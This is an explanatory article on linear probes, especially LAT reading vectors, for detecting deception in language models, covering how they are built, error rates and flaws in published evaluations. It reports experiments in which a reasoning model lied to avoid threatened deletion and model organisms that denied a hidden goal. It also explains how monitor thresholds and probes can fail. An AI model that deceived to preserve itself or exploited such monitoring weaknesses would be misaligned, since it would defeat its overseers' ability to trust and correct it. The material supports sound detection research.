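# LAT probes for detecting deception in a language model, and the checks they need before use

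## What LAT stands for and what a probe reads

A LAT probe is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers find the direction by running the model on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to answer honestly or to deceive. They measure how far the activations for a new response lie along that direction, and take a high value as a sign of deception.

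LAT here stands for linear artificial tomography. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, modelled the method on brain imaging. They present stimuli to the language model, record its activity and fit a linear model to the recordings. The method does not change the language model's weights, the parameters learned in training.

LAT was already short for latent adversarial training, a technique for making neural networks harder to fool. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) used the abbreviation in this sense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied a version of the technique to language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Unlike tomography, which measures a model without changing it, this method changes the model's weights. An adversary disturbs the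 activations to provoke bad behaviour, and training continues until the model behaves well anyway.

The two meanings of LAT are easy to confuse because both methods work on the same internal vectors, and Phillip Guo is an author of both the tomography paper and the language-model training paper. Both meanings are still in use, tomography in *L2V-CoT* (2025) and the training method in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026). A phrase such as "latent adversarial training probe" mixes up the two. Work on deception probes uses LAT in the tomographic sense. For example, *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) extracts "deception vectors" with LAT and reports 89% accuracy in detecting deception.

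### Activations, layers and a weighted sum

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, several thousand numbers long in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gathers information from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens, a feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. Leaving out normalisation steps, as Wang and colleagues do, the update is

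X′ = X + Attn(X) + FFN(X + Attn(X)),

where X holds the token vectors that enter the layer and X′ those that leave it. Because each layer adds to its input and does not replace it, researchers call the running total the residual stream, a term that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

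In probing, an activation is one of these vectors at one layer and one token. Reading it means running the model and copying the vector as the model computes it. Copying doesn't affect the output, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only if the developer has published the weights. A 200-token answer from a 40-layer model produces 8,000 vectors, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which layers and tokens to use. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual linear probe as using a single layer and a single token. Zou and colleagues' lie detector instead sums scores over the middle 20 layers, where their readings were most accurate.

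A linear probe turns an activation h into one number by multiplying each entry by a weight, adding up the products and adding a constant:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

A weighted sum of activations can separate honest from deceptive responses even when no single entry can. Suppose each response has only two entries, with activations of (1, 3) and (4, 6) for two honest responses and (3, 1) and (6, 4) for two deceptive ones. Honest and deceptive responses alternate when sorted by either entry, so neither entry alone separates them. With weights of +1 and −1, however, both honest responses score −2 and both deceptive ones score +2, so any threshold between those values separates them.

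The arithmetic is the same with thousands of entries. The weights define a direction, and the sum gives an activation's position along it, ignoring all variation at right angles to it. Two classes separate well when the gap between them along this direction is large compared with the spread within each class. With more entries than training examples, some set of weights will nearly always separate those examples, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore very weak evidence that the probe works, and it must be tested on new data.

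Whether a model represents honesty along a direction is an empirical question. The general idea that models represent features this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, survey the evidence and find much stronger support for the weak form, on which some features are linear, than for the claim that all of them are. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments. Accuracy was at chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions of the larger models trained to reason. They also removed each direction they found and searched again, finding about 20 usable directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. A single direction may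 therefore capture only part of what distinguishes deceptive text.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts that probing began as a way to diagnose what information can be linearly decoded from a frozen network, and that researchers only later used it for monitoring. A LAT reading vector and a supervised linear probe both compute a weighted sum of activations. LAT usually takes its weights from the main axis of variation among differences between contrasting activations, while a supervised probe learns them from labelled examples.

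### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To use a score as an alarm, somebody has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags a response. The table shows ten invented scores, five from honest responses and five from deceptive ones, with the threshold at 5.5. Flagged scores are in bold. The last column shows the scores for the same responses after a change in the setting, such as a new prompt format, has raised each one by 3.

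| Response | True class | Score in testing | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest | 1 | 4 |
| B | honest | 2 | 5 |
| C | honest | 3 | **6** |
| D | honest | 4 | **7** |
| E | deceptive | 5 | **8** |
| F | honest | **6** | **9** |
| G | deceptive | **7** | **10** |
| H | deceptive | **8** | **11** |
| I | deceptive | **9** | **12** |
| J | deceptive | **10** | **13** |

The false-positive rate is the share of honest responses that the monitor flags. In testing, it flagged one of five (response F), or 20%. Recall is the share of deceptive responses that it flags. It flagged four of five, missing only response E, so recall was 80%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, and lowering it does the reverse.

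AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores above a randomly chosen honest one. The table contains 25 such pairs, and the deceptive response scores higher in all but one (E against F), so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96, compared with 0.5 for chance.

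After the change, the AUROC is still 0.96 because the ten responses are in the same order. But the threshold of 5.5 now flags three of the five honest responses, a false-positive rate of 60%. If every score had fallen by 3 instead, the monitor would have raised no false alarms but caught only two of the five deceptive responses. The AUROC would be 0.96 in that case too, so it can't be used to detect either shift. Moving the threshold by the same 3 points would restore the original results, but someone would first have to know that the scores had moved.

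Readings from real detectors also shift between datasets. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector of backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) that has this problem, although it scores something other than activations. Its average reading on clean inputs ranged from about 0.68 on a summarisation dataset to 0.83 on a mathematics dataset. Its AUROC was 0.874 on the summarisation dataset and at least 0.965 on three others, so the signal was still present on each dataset, but a threshold set on one could be badly wrong on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers detectors of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), uses "calibration transfer" to mean a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new harmless traffic.

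A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many deceptive cases even without distribution shift. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a linear probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. AUROC weights every pair of honest and deceptive scores equally, but a strict threshold falls among the few highest honest scores, where raising it slightly can make the probe miss a large share of the deceptive cases.

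### False statements, lies and strategic deception

All of these measures require labels, and "deceptive" is a hard label to assign because it depends on why the model made a false statement. Suppose a model tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it learned the wrong answer in training, it has made a mistake. If it learned the right answer but gives the wrong one, it has lied. If it lies so that the user will book the wrong flight, it has deceived strategically.

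Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts an incorrect answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the correct one. Hollinsworth and colleagues use "knowing falsehood" for any statement that the model believes to be false, even if it is true. By their definition, a model convinced that Australia's capital is Sydney would be lying if it answered Canberra. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something: the context clearly establishes it, the model says it once a pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model's training required it to learn it.

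Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in another party in order to bring about some outcome. They contrast it with a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, which may be acting on reflex without trying to affect what Alice believes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses a broader definition, under which deception is strategic if the tendency to deceive depends on particular rewards, incentives or instructions. The difference matters for probes because a model that follows a prompt instruction to lie would meet the 2024 definition, but Smith and colleagues doubt that such lying necessarily involves any intent to deceive.

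A probe is most likely to work on lies. When a model is simply mistaken, its activations may contain nothing that marks the statement as false, and Smith and colleagues would not expect a detector to catch, say, a wrong answer about an event after the model's training data ends. When a model lies, it has information that contradicts its statement, and its activations may contain a trace of that mismatch. Many probes described as deception detectors are designed to detect lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which evaluates eight earlier linear probes, notes that some self-described deception probes are effectively trained as lie detectors.

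Such a probe would catch strategic deception only when the deception includes a lie, so it could miss a true but misleading answer or a well-timed silence. Smith and colleagues therefore expect a detector of known falsehoods to miss more cases than a true deception detector would. As a partial remedy, they suggest asking the model follow-up questions and checking whether its answers to those are lies. Detecting the strategic purpose itself is far more speculative because, they argue, researchers still lack examples confidently labelled as strategic deception on which to test such a detector.

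A high score doesn't always mean the model is lying. The detector that Zou and colleagues built also responded to hallucinations, where a model makes things up without necessarily having the correct information. In one test, the model played a student who had thrown away the teacher's gradebook and then claimed a B+ instead of a D-. The detector responded to the lie, but also flagged phrases in which the model only discussed how suspicious a lie might look.

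### Why anyone wants such a detector

One advantage of probes is that they need little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a linear probe adds one multiplication per entry, whereas a second language model that reads the transcript must do all its own processing. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found simple probes comparable to medium-sized language-model monitors at a small fraction of the computation, assuming the activations are already available. It proposes using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower method that needs more computation.

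Probes are also attractive because activations may differ where the text does not. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them would have had no basis for telling them apart. A probe trained on other kinds of falsehood separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold carried over from its usual data, it caught 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%. This probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens together, which makes it much more flexible than a single LAT direction. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in the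 same setting.

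## Building a LAT reading vector step by step

The details of LAT's three steps (stimuli, recordings and a linear model) depend on whether the property of interest is a concept, such as truthfulness or happiness, or a function. Zou and colleagues use "function" to mean something the model does, such as lying or following an instruction.

### Writing the prompts

A prompt for a concept contains some text, the stimulus, and leads the model to judge how much of the concept is in that text. For truthfulness, the stimulus is a question with an answer. The prompt places these between "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer" and "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". To predict the next word, the model has to assess the answer, so its activations at that point should contain the assessment. When Zou and colleagues read happiness from short scenarios, leaving out the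 text around the stimulus greatly reduced accuracy.

Building a reading vector for a function requires two versions of each prompt, an experimental version that makes the model perform the function and a reference version that does not. For honesty, the researchers told the model either "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" or the same instruction with "a dishonest person". They put a statement into the model's side of the conversation, as if the model had written it. They used only the true statements from a collection of true and false sentences that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023.

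Both prompts in a contrast pair end with the same true sentence and differ only in the instruction, so the sentence itself can't explain a difference in activations. But this also means the model doesn't lie while the researchers collect the data. The "dishonest" activations come from the model processing a true sentence after an instruction to be dishonest.

### Recording the activations

Write Rep(M, x) for the activations that model M computes for input x at a given layer, one vector per token, and [−1] for the vector at the last token. For a concept c with template T_c and a set of stimuli S, the recordings are

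A_c = { Rep(M, T_c(s_i))[−1] : s_i ∈ S },

which is one vector per stimulus at each layer. For a function f, each stimulus is an instruction q_i with a response a_i. The researchers cut the response off after its first token, then after its second, and so on, and record the last token each time:

A_f^± = { Rep(M, T_f^±(q_i, a_i^k))[−1] : (q_i, a_i) ∈ S, 0 < k ≤ |a_i| }.

Here T_f^+ is the experimental template, T_f^− is the reference template, a_i^k is the response cut off after k tokens, and |a_i| is its full length. A statement of 12 tokens gives 12 vectors under each instruction. *Representation Engineering* argues for using every token because the model has to exercise the function each time it produces one. But the 12 vectors overlap heavily in content, so they are much weaker evidence than vectors from 12 separate statements.

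For concepts, the vector is read at the last token by default, but it can also be read at the concept word itself. The choice can affect how easily a hint in the prompt misleads the reading. Zou and colleagues tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. When they added a sentence in which the user suggested an answer, accuracy fell from 53.9% to 37.9% at the last token, but only from 52.4% to 51.8% at the middle token of "truthfulness". On another dataset, however, the largest LLaMA-2 model lost more accuracy at the word's final token than at the end of the prompt.

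### Finding the shared direction

The third step looks for the direction in which the contrasting activations differ. Subtracting one activation in a contrast pair from the other cancels what they have in common, such as the topic of the sentence, and leaves the effect of the instruction plus some variation peculiar to that pair. Zou and colleagues then usually apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. PCA subtracts the average difference d̄ from every difference d_i and finds the unit vector v along which the remainders vary most, that is, the one that maximises

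Σ_i (v·(d_i − d̄))².

This vector, the first principal component, is the reading vector.

Subtracting the average removes the effect the researchers are looking for. Suppose each difference is d_i = m + e_i, where m is the effect of the instruction, the same in every pair, and e_i is the remainder specific to pair i. The average is then roughly m, so subtracting it leaves roughly the e_i, and PCA finds their main axis instead of m.

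Their remedy is to reverse every second difference, so that the input to PCA is

(−1)^i (A_f^{+(i)} − A_f^{−(i)}).

About half the vectors now contain +m and half contain −m. Their average is close to zero, so subtracting it removes almost nothing, and the difference between +m and −m becomes the largest source of variation. This step is unnecessary for concepts if the researchers pair the stimuli at random, because some differences then go from more truthful to less truthful and others go the opposite way.

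Four invented pairs with two-entry activations show the effect.

| Pair | Honest minus dishonest | After centring | With alternating signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) | (2, 0.2) |
| 2 | (2, −0.2) | (0, −0.2) | (−2, 0.2) |
| 3 | (1.8, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1) | (1.8, 0.1) |
| 4 | (2.2, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | (−2.2, 0.1) |

Every difference is about 2 along the first axis and close to 0 along the second, so the shared direction is (1, 0). The average difference is exactly (2, 0). After subtracting it, the sum of the squared first entries is 0.08, the sum of the squared second entries is 0.10, and the sum of the products of the two entries is −0.04. The top component is then about (0.62, −0.79), 52 degrees away from the shared direction. If the signs of the differences alternate, the average is only (−0.1, 0.15). Subtracting that average leaves the same three sums at 16.04, 0.01 and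 0.02, and the top component is (1, 0) to two decimal places.

In this example, the tilted vector would still score the honest activation higher in all four pairs, but only because the leftovers also happened to vary along the first axis. Zou and colleagues also normalise each difference before the PCA. If this means scaling each difference to length 1, the first entries become almost identical, between 0.995 and 0.999. Without alternating signs, the top component is then nearly (0, 1), which orders only two of the four pairs correctly, no better than chance.

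*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024) adapts the code that Zou and colleagues released. It explicitly subtracts the training average before fitting the PCA, which matches the textbook definition. If all the differences passed to it run from dishonest to honest, it will return a direction without an error message, but that direction may be wrong.

A simpler solution is to skip PCA and average the differences. In the example, the average is (2, 0), which already points the right way. *L2V-CoT* uses this average and still calls the method LAT. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe the last step of LAT as either PCA or a supervised probe. Readers therefore can't tell from the name alone how a vector was calculated.

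To read a new input x, the researchers take the dot product of its activation with the reading vector,

score = Rep(M, x)·v.

Floyed's code first subtracts a stored training average, which shifts all scores at a layer by the same amount. According to a comment in the code, this makes no difference because scoring is comparative. That is true when the task is to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, as in many of the original tests. But a monitor that scores one response at a time has no other scores to compare it with, so it needs a threshold, which the LAT procedure doesn't provide.

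### Choosing the sign and the layer

PCA does not determine the sign of the reading vector, because if v maximises the variance, so does −v. The sign therefore has to be set by other means, so that it is known which direction corresponds to honesty. With the wrong sign, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would have one of 0.05. The error can be harder to notice when a detector adds up scores from many layers, because a layer with the wrong sign cancels part of the signal from the others.

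A few labelled examples are enough to choose the sign of each layer's component. Floyed's code projects labelled training examples onto the component and counts how often the positive example in a group has the highest score and how often it has the lowest. If the lowest is more common, the code reverses the sign for that layer, and a tie leaves the sign positive. Labelling takes no extra work for an honesty vector, since the researcher knows which instruction went with which activation. Zou and colleagues call their procedure unsupervised because the PCA uses no labels, but they use labels to select the sign and the layer.

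PCA produces a different vector at each layer, and some work much better than others. Researchers usually score the vectors on a small validation set and keep the best one. With many layers and few examples, a vector can score well by luck. Suppose a researcher uses five labelled pairs to choose among 40 layers, none of which contains any signal. Each layer has a 1 in 32 chance of ordering all five pairs correctly and the same chance of ordering them all incorrectly, which the sign correction would turn into a perfect score. On average, two or three of the 40 layers would get a perfect score.

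The original experiments used validation sets of about this size. For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues extracted the truthfulness direction from three different sources:

- 50 training questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam benchmark, with 25 further questions to choose the sign and layer;
- five examples that LLaMA-2-Chat-13B had written, with five more for the choice;
- the six example questions that accompany TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false answer, which served for both purposes.

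The paper's appendix also gives the accuracy at whichever layer scored best on the test. For the 13-billion-parameter model and the six example questions, this was 64.2%, compared with 54.2% at the layer chosen in advance. A researcher who picked the layer after seeing the test results would have reported accuracy ten points higher without improving the method. For the largest model, the gap was never more than about two points, so the risk varies with the model and the data. Researchers can avoid it in every case by choosing the sign and layer on one set of labelled examples and reporting accuracy on another.

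### What the original tests found

The original LAT results date from 2023 and mostly concern LLaMA-2 models. On new examples, the honesty vector distinguished instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest more than 90% of the time. Since the same kind of true statement followed both instructions, this figure measures how well the vector identifies which instruction was given. A vector could do this by tracking an intention to deceive, or by tracking whether the word "dishonest" appeared a few tokens earlier.

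The TruthfulQA results are for a different vector, extracted with the concept prompt. Zou and colleagues used the version of the test in which the model has to pick the one correct answer from several. They compared the LAT score with two other methods. The standard method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the other prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness in words, from "very low" to "very high". The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the ranges cover the three sources of stimuli.

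| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Most probable answer | Rating in words | LAT, layer chosen in advance | LAT, best layer on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 | 58.3–59.8 |
| 13 billion | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 | 55.5–64.2 |
| 70 billion | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 | 68.1–71.0 |

LAT improves on the standard method by a large margin for every model. A direction found with exam questions also worked on questions about popular misconceptions, which is evidence that it captures something general. LAT's gain over simply asking the model is much less consistent. It was more than 20 points for the smallest model, but between -0.7 and 3.9 points for the middle-sized one.

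The gap between LAT and the standard method shows that the activations contain information about correctness that the standard method doesn't use. It doesn't show whether the model is deceiving anyone, because here the model is judging answers that the benchmark supplies. Zou and colleagues attribute much of the gap to dishonesty, meaning that the model has the right answer internally and gives another. This claim goes beyond the data, because the standard method measures which answer is more probable as text, and a widespread misconception can be very probable text even for a model that would reject it when asked.

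Their 20-layer lie detector uses the honesty vector with the sign reversed, so that a high total means dishonesty. They tried it on situations that gave the model a reason to lie without instructing it to. In one comparison, the model Vicuna-33B-Uncensored confessed when the user asked what it would tell a teacher after copying a friend's homework, but claimed self-defence when asked what it would tell the police after killing someone. The scores were visibly higher for the claim of self-defence.

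Zou and colleagues demonstrated the detector on a handful of conversations, gave no false-positive rate or recall, and left a full evaluation to later work. The demonstrations include false alarms. In a version of the gradebook story where the model admitted to its D-, the detector still responded to the words "say that I did better", in a sentence where the model mentioned the temptation to lie and rejected it. A similar indicator for immorality responded to "use the gun" in a harmless answer, and the researchers suggested that it may not reliably track intent. A vector made by contrasting the words "honest" and "dishonest" could well respond to dishonesty as a topic, and a monitor built on it would tend to flag models that discuss deception openly.

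Their appendix also reports tests on five question-answering benchmarks, in which they repeated the extraction ten times with different random stimuli. Occasionally a run performed much worse than the average. They attribute this to having far fewer stimuli than entries in an activation, typically 5 to 128 pairs against several thousand entries. For instance, if the true answers in a small sample happen to be longer than the false ones, length may be the largest difference between the activations, and PCA will return a direction for length. Repeating the extraction with new samples takes little compute and can show whether this has happened.

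### Prediction and cause

A reading vector that predicts honesty need not have anything to do with how the model produces honest answers. Zou and colleagues therefore recommend testing a direction in several ways, and they illustrate this with utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. They gave LLaMA-2-Chat-13B pairs of scenarios in which one was more pleasant than the other, and derived a direction by five methods:

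- the difference between the activations for the words "Love" and "Hate";
- PCA without labels;
- K-means, which divides the activations into two clusters without labels and takes the difference between their centres;
- the difference between the average activations for pleasant and unpleasant scenarios;
- logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier on labelled examples.

They then ran three tests on each direction. The first measured how accurately it picked out the more pleasant scenario. For the second they cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue them, once with the direction added to its activations (h + v) and once with it subtracted (h − v). A separate sentiment classifier checked whether adding the direction gave the more positive continuation. The third test removed the direction from the activations,

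h′ = h − ((h·v)/‖v‖²) v,

and measured how far accuracy fell.

Logistic regression predicted most accurately, but adding or subtracting its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The direction from "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it did not noticeably change accuracy. PCA and K-means had substantial effects in all three tests, and the difference between averages did best overall.

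An activation contains many quantities that correlate with pleasantness, but only some of them influence what the model does next. Logistic regression finds the combination of entries that best separates the labelled examples, and a small but regular side effect can separate them as well as a quantity the model uses. Changing that side effect wouldn't change the model's behaviour. A direction that steers poorly can still be useful for monitoring, which only requires prediction. However, if it tracks a side effect, its accuracy depends on the side effect continuing to accompany the real cause in new situations. The experiment covers one concept in one model and uses a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for pleasantness, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the five methods.

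There is positive but modest evidence that the honesty vector plays a causal role. Adding it made a model tell the truth about the world's highest mountain when the user had told it to lie, and subtracting it made the model lie when it would otherwise have told the truth. On TruthfulQA, adding a reading vector raised standard accuracy from 31.0% to 34.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 42.4% for the 13-billion-parameter model. In the same experiment, Zou and colleagues also ran each question twice, once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and added the difference between the two sets of activations. This raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0% respectively, so a single fixed direction apparently captures only part of what the instruction changes.

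### LAT on a reasoning model

Wang and colleagues applied LAT to QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their abstract is about reasoning models in general, but they experimented only on this one. They wanted examples of strategic deception. By their definition, the model must acknowledge the truth in its written reasoning and decide there to depart from it, and the departure must serve a goal.

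The experiment used 5,497 statements from the Azaria and Mitchell collection about cities, companies, animals, elements, inventions and scientific facts. Each prompt contained a statement and a yes-or-no question about it from the user. The threat version warned the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. The neutral version contained no threat, and the option version told the model that it could choose to lie or be honest. Under threat, the model lied in at least 60% of cases in every category.

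They recorded the activation at the last token of the threat and neutral prompts for 400 training samples, subtracted the neutral activation from the threat activation, and took the first principal component at each of the model's 64 layers. Their formula contains no alternating signs. If their software centred the differences, as PCA normally does, the component would be the main axis of the leftovers and not the shared effect of the threat. To classify a new prompt they computed the cosine similarity between its activation and the vector, then converted it with

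p = (cosine + 1)/2.

The score p is the cosine rescaled to run from 0 to 1, although it is described as a probability. A cosine of 0.2 gives p = 0.6, but the procedure does not ensure that 60% of cases with that score are deceptive.

Wang and colleagues report 89% detection accuracy in their abstract and introduction, but in the results section they present curves for each layer and don't say which layer, or which average over layers, the figure refers to. Performance was poor in the early layers and steadier between layers 39 and 50, with dips at layers 38 and 51. The classifiers did worst on companies, where the model's knowledge was weakest, while those at some layers made no errors on animals and scientific facts. If Wang and colleagues chose the best of 64 layers on the test data, the 89% figure would be too high, for the reason the TruthfulQA results illustrate.

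The test's design also makes high accuracy easier to reach than it sounds. The test set, whose size they do not report, combined threat prompts with option prompts. In their baseline for the steering experiment, the model never lied under the option prompt. If the same held in the test set, the option cases could reveal false alarms but not missed lies, and nearly all the lies would have come with a threat. A rule that flagged every threat prompt as a lie, regardless of what the model did, would then be right in all the option cases and in every threat case where the model lied. With equal numbers of the two prompts and a lie rate of 78% under threat, its accuracy would be 89%. The formula also takes the activation from the end of the prompt, before the model has begun to reason or answer, which makes it more plausible that the classifier was detecting the threat. Comparing lies with truthful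 answers under the same threat would help to show whether it detects lies or only threats.

Their steering experiment is better evidence that the vectors are related to lying. With the option prompt, adding the vectors at layers 39 to 55 raised the share of lies from 0 to 40%, and another 8% of responses broke the required format. However, some of these lies do not fit their own definition of strategic deception. In one example, the model's reasoning concluded that it should be honest and confirm that bats are mammals, but it then answered "No", so the vector changed the answer without any written decision to deceive.

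A second set of experiments comes closer to deception in ordinary conversation. The model played a professional with something to hide, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and another language model rated its answers from 0 for truthful to 1 for completely deceptive. Wang and colleagues extracted an honesty vector from 160 of these scenarios. Adding it lowered the average rating from 0.70 to 0.59, and subtracting it raised the rating to 0.83. For comparison, instructing the model to be honest gave an average of 0.53. Wang and colleagues report no detection accuracy for the role-play, so the 89% applies only to yes-or-no questions about simple facts.

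## Fitting a supervised probe to the same contrasts

LAT uses the labels on its contrast pairs only to choose a sign and a layer. Many later deception probes keep the pairs but train a classifier on the labels, with +1 for activations recorded under the deceptive instruction and −1 for those under the honest one. This fixes the sign and removes the need to reverse every second difference. But if both activations in a pair come from the same true sentence, the classifier still learns only to tell the two instructions apart, so the doubt about what a LAT vector measures applies to the classifier too.

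### Logistic regression and the penalty on large weights

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It converts the probe's score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

and chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

J(w, b) = (1/N) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(w·h_i + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example i, and λ is a number the researcher picks. The first part is the logistic loss. An example with a score of 0 adds 0.69 to the sum, one with a score of 3 on the correct side adds 0.05, and one with a score of 3 on the wrong side adds 3.05. Confident mistakes therefore add the most to the loss, and examples already far on the correct side hardly affect the result.

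The second part penalises large weights. When there are more entries than examples, some direction usually separates the training data perfectly. Doubling the weights along that direction pushes every example further onto its correct side and lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights grow for as long as training continues. The penalty stops this growth. It also changes the direction, because a small weight on a strong signal incurs a smaller penalty than large weights on many weak ones.

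A penalty matters less when a probe has far more training examples than weights. The linear probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues have at most 8,192 weights per layer and about 153,000 training examples, and their loss has no penalty term. They also tried weight decay, a similar method that shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, but the best setting their search found was zero.

### The difference of means

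A simpler probe needs no optimisation. Average the deceptive activations to get μ₊, average the honest ones to get μ₋, and use

w = μ₊ − μ₋.

With contrast pairs, this is the same average difference that some versions of LAT use in place of PCA. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls the result a mass-mean probe and explains how logistic regression can find a different direction. Suppose an activation has two entries, and deception moves the first from −1 to +1. In the training data, a long answer also raises both entries by 2 and a short one lowers both by 2. In a new setting, length affects only the second entry. The table shows the scores from two sets of weights.

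| Response | Training activation | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, −1) | New activation | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, long | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | −1 | −3 |
| Honest, short | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, long | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| Deceptive, short | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 | (1, −2) | 1 | 3 |

The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which deception moves the activations. On the training data it ranks the long honest answer above the short deceptive one, so its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the direction with the widest gap between the classes, here (1, −1). These weights cancel out length and separate the training data perfectly. In the new setting, length no longer affects the first entry, so the weights (1, −1) subtract an effect that isn't there.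 Their AUROC falls to 0.75, while that of the difference of means rises to 1.

The difference of means can make the same adjustment if it takes into account how the activations vary within each class. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each entry and how each pair of entries varies together. The adjusted direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

which statisticians know as linear discriminant analysis. If both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes, and logistic regression with unlimited data arrives at the same direction. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) expects the two directions to differ more when the classes are harder to separate.

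Each method relies on a different assumption. The plain difference of means needs only two averages. It is the best choice when activations vary equally in every direction, which is rarely true. The adjusted version assumes that both classes have the same covariance and that researchers can estimate it. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of deception are a weighted sum of the entries, but it does not require Gaussian data. The adjusted version and logistic regression also assume that incidental features such as length will vary in new data as they did in training. Marks and Tegmark therefore apply the adjustment only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

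With equal numbers of each class and a very large penalty λ, the weights that minimise J are approximately (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ), a scaled-down difference of means. Reducing λ lets the probe's direction move away from the difference of means to fit the training data better. Choosing λ on the training distribution favours this movement, so a researcher who wants the probe to work in new settings should choose λ on examples from a setting left out of training.

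Marks and Tegmark compared the methods on LLaMA-2 models with simple true and false statements. The difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression, including on topics and sentence forms absent from the training data. Changing activations along the difference-of-means direction also affected the model's output more. This matches Zou and colleagues' results for utility, where the logistic direction predicted well but barely steered the model. Neither experiment involved a model with a reason to deceive.

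### Layers, tokens and averaging

A supervised probe still requires choosing which of the model's activations to read. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice with an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They ran the model on a true statement about Toronto and a false one about Chicago, copied single activations from the true run into the false one, and checked whether the model became more likely to answer "TRUE". Apart from those at the city's name and the end of the prompt, the activations with the largest effect were at the statement's last word and the punctuation after it. They used the activations at the punctuation because those at the last word sometimes reflected mainly the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

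A deceptive response can run to many sentences, and nobody knows in advance which token will reveal the deception. The usual solution is to train on several tokens per example and average the scores over the whole response at test time. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd token, but it also makes a short lie in a long response harder to detect. If 10 tokens of a 200-token answer score 6 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.3.

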